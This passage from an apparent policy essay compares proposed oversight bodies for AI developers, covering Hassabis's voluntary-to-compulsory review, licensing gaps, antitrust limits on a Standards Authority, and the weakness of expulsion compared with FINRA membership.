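| Long-Term Stock Exchange | The company may have to list elsewhere | The same rule at every exchange |
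| Gadinis's board | No auditor can confirm that the developer meets the standard | Regulators or customers that insist on an audit |

Only two of these designs, Hassabis's compulsory stage and Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators, would make it illegal to refuse oversight, and both depend on legislation. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the voluntary tests had worked well enough to become compulsory. If developers had a lot of influence over that decision, they could keep finding reasons to delay it. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of a non-profit safety group, said Hassabis's plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory review.

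Even the compulsory review, like a licence that applies only at release, would not cover a model that a developer uses internally. Americans could also still download a model whose parameters a foreign developer had published abroad.

Without a law, the members of the Standards Authority could act together to pressure a company that had not joined. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI companies and could decline to host models the authority had not approved. American competition law makes this risky. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters complained that the gas industry's association had refused its product a seal of approval and that utilities would not supply gas to heaters without one. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. The companies would face similar legal questions if they agreed to slow development.

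Expelling a member would also be a weak threat. If five developers shared the authority's costs equally, losing one would cut its budget by 20%, while an average FINRA member makes up about 0.03% of the membership. An expelled developer could keep selling its models, whereas a broker that loses its FINRA membership normally has to close. Government departments could make expulsion a stronger threat, without waiting for a general licensing law, by buying only from developers that submit to review, though a developer with enough private customers could still decline.
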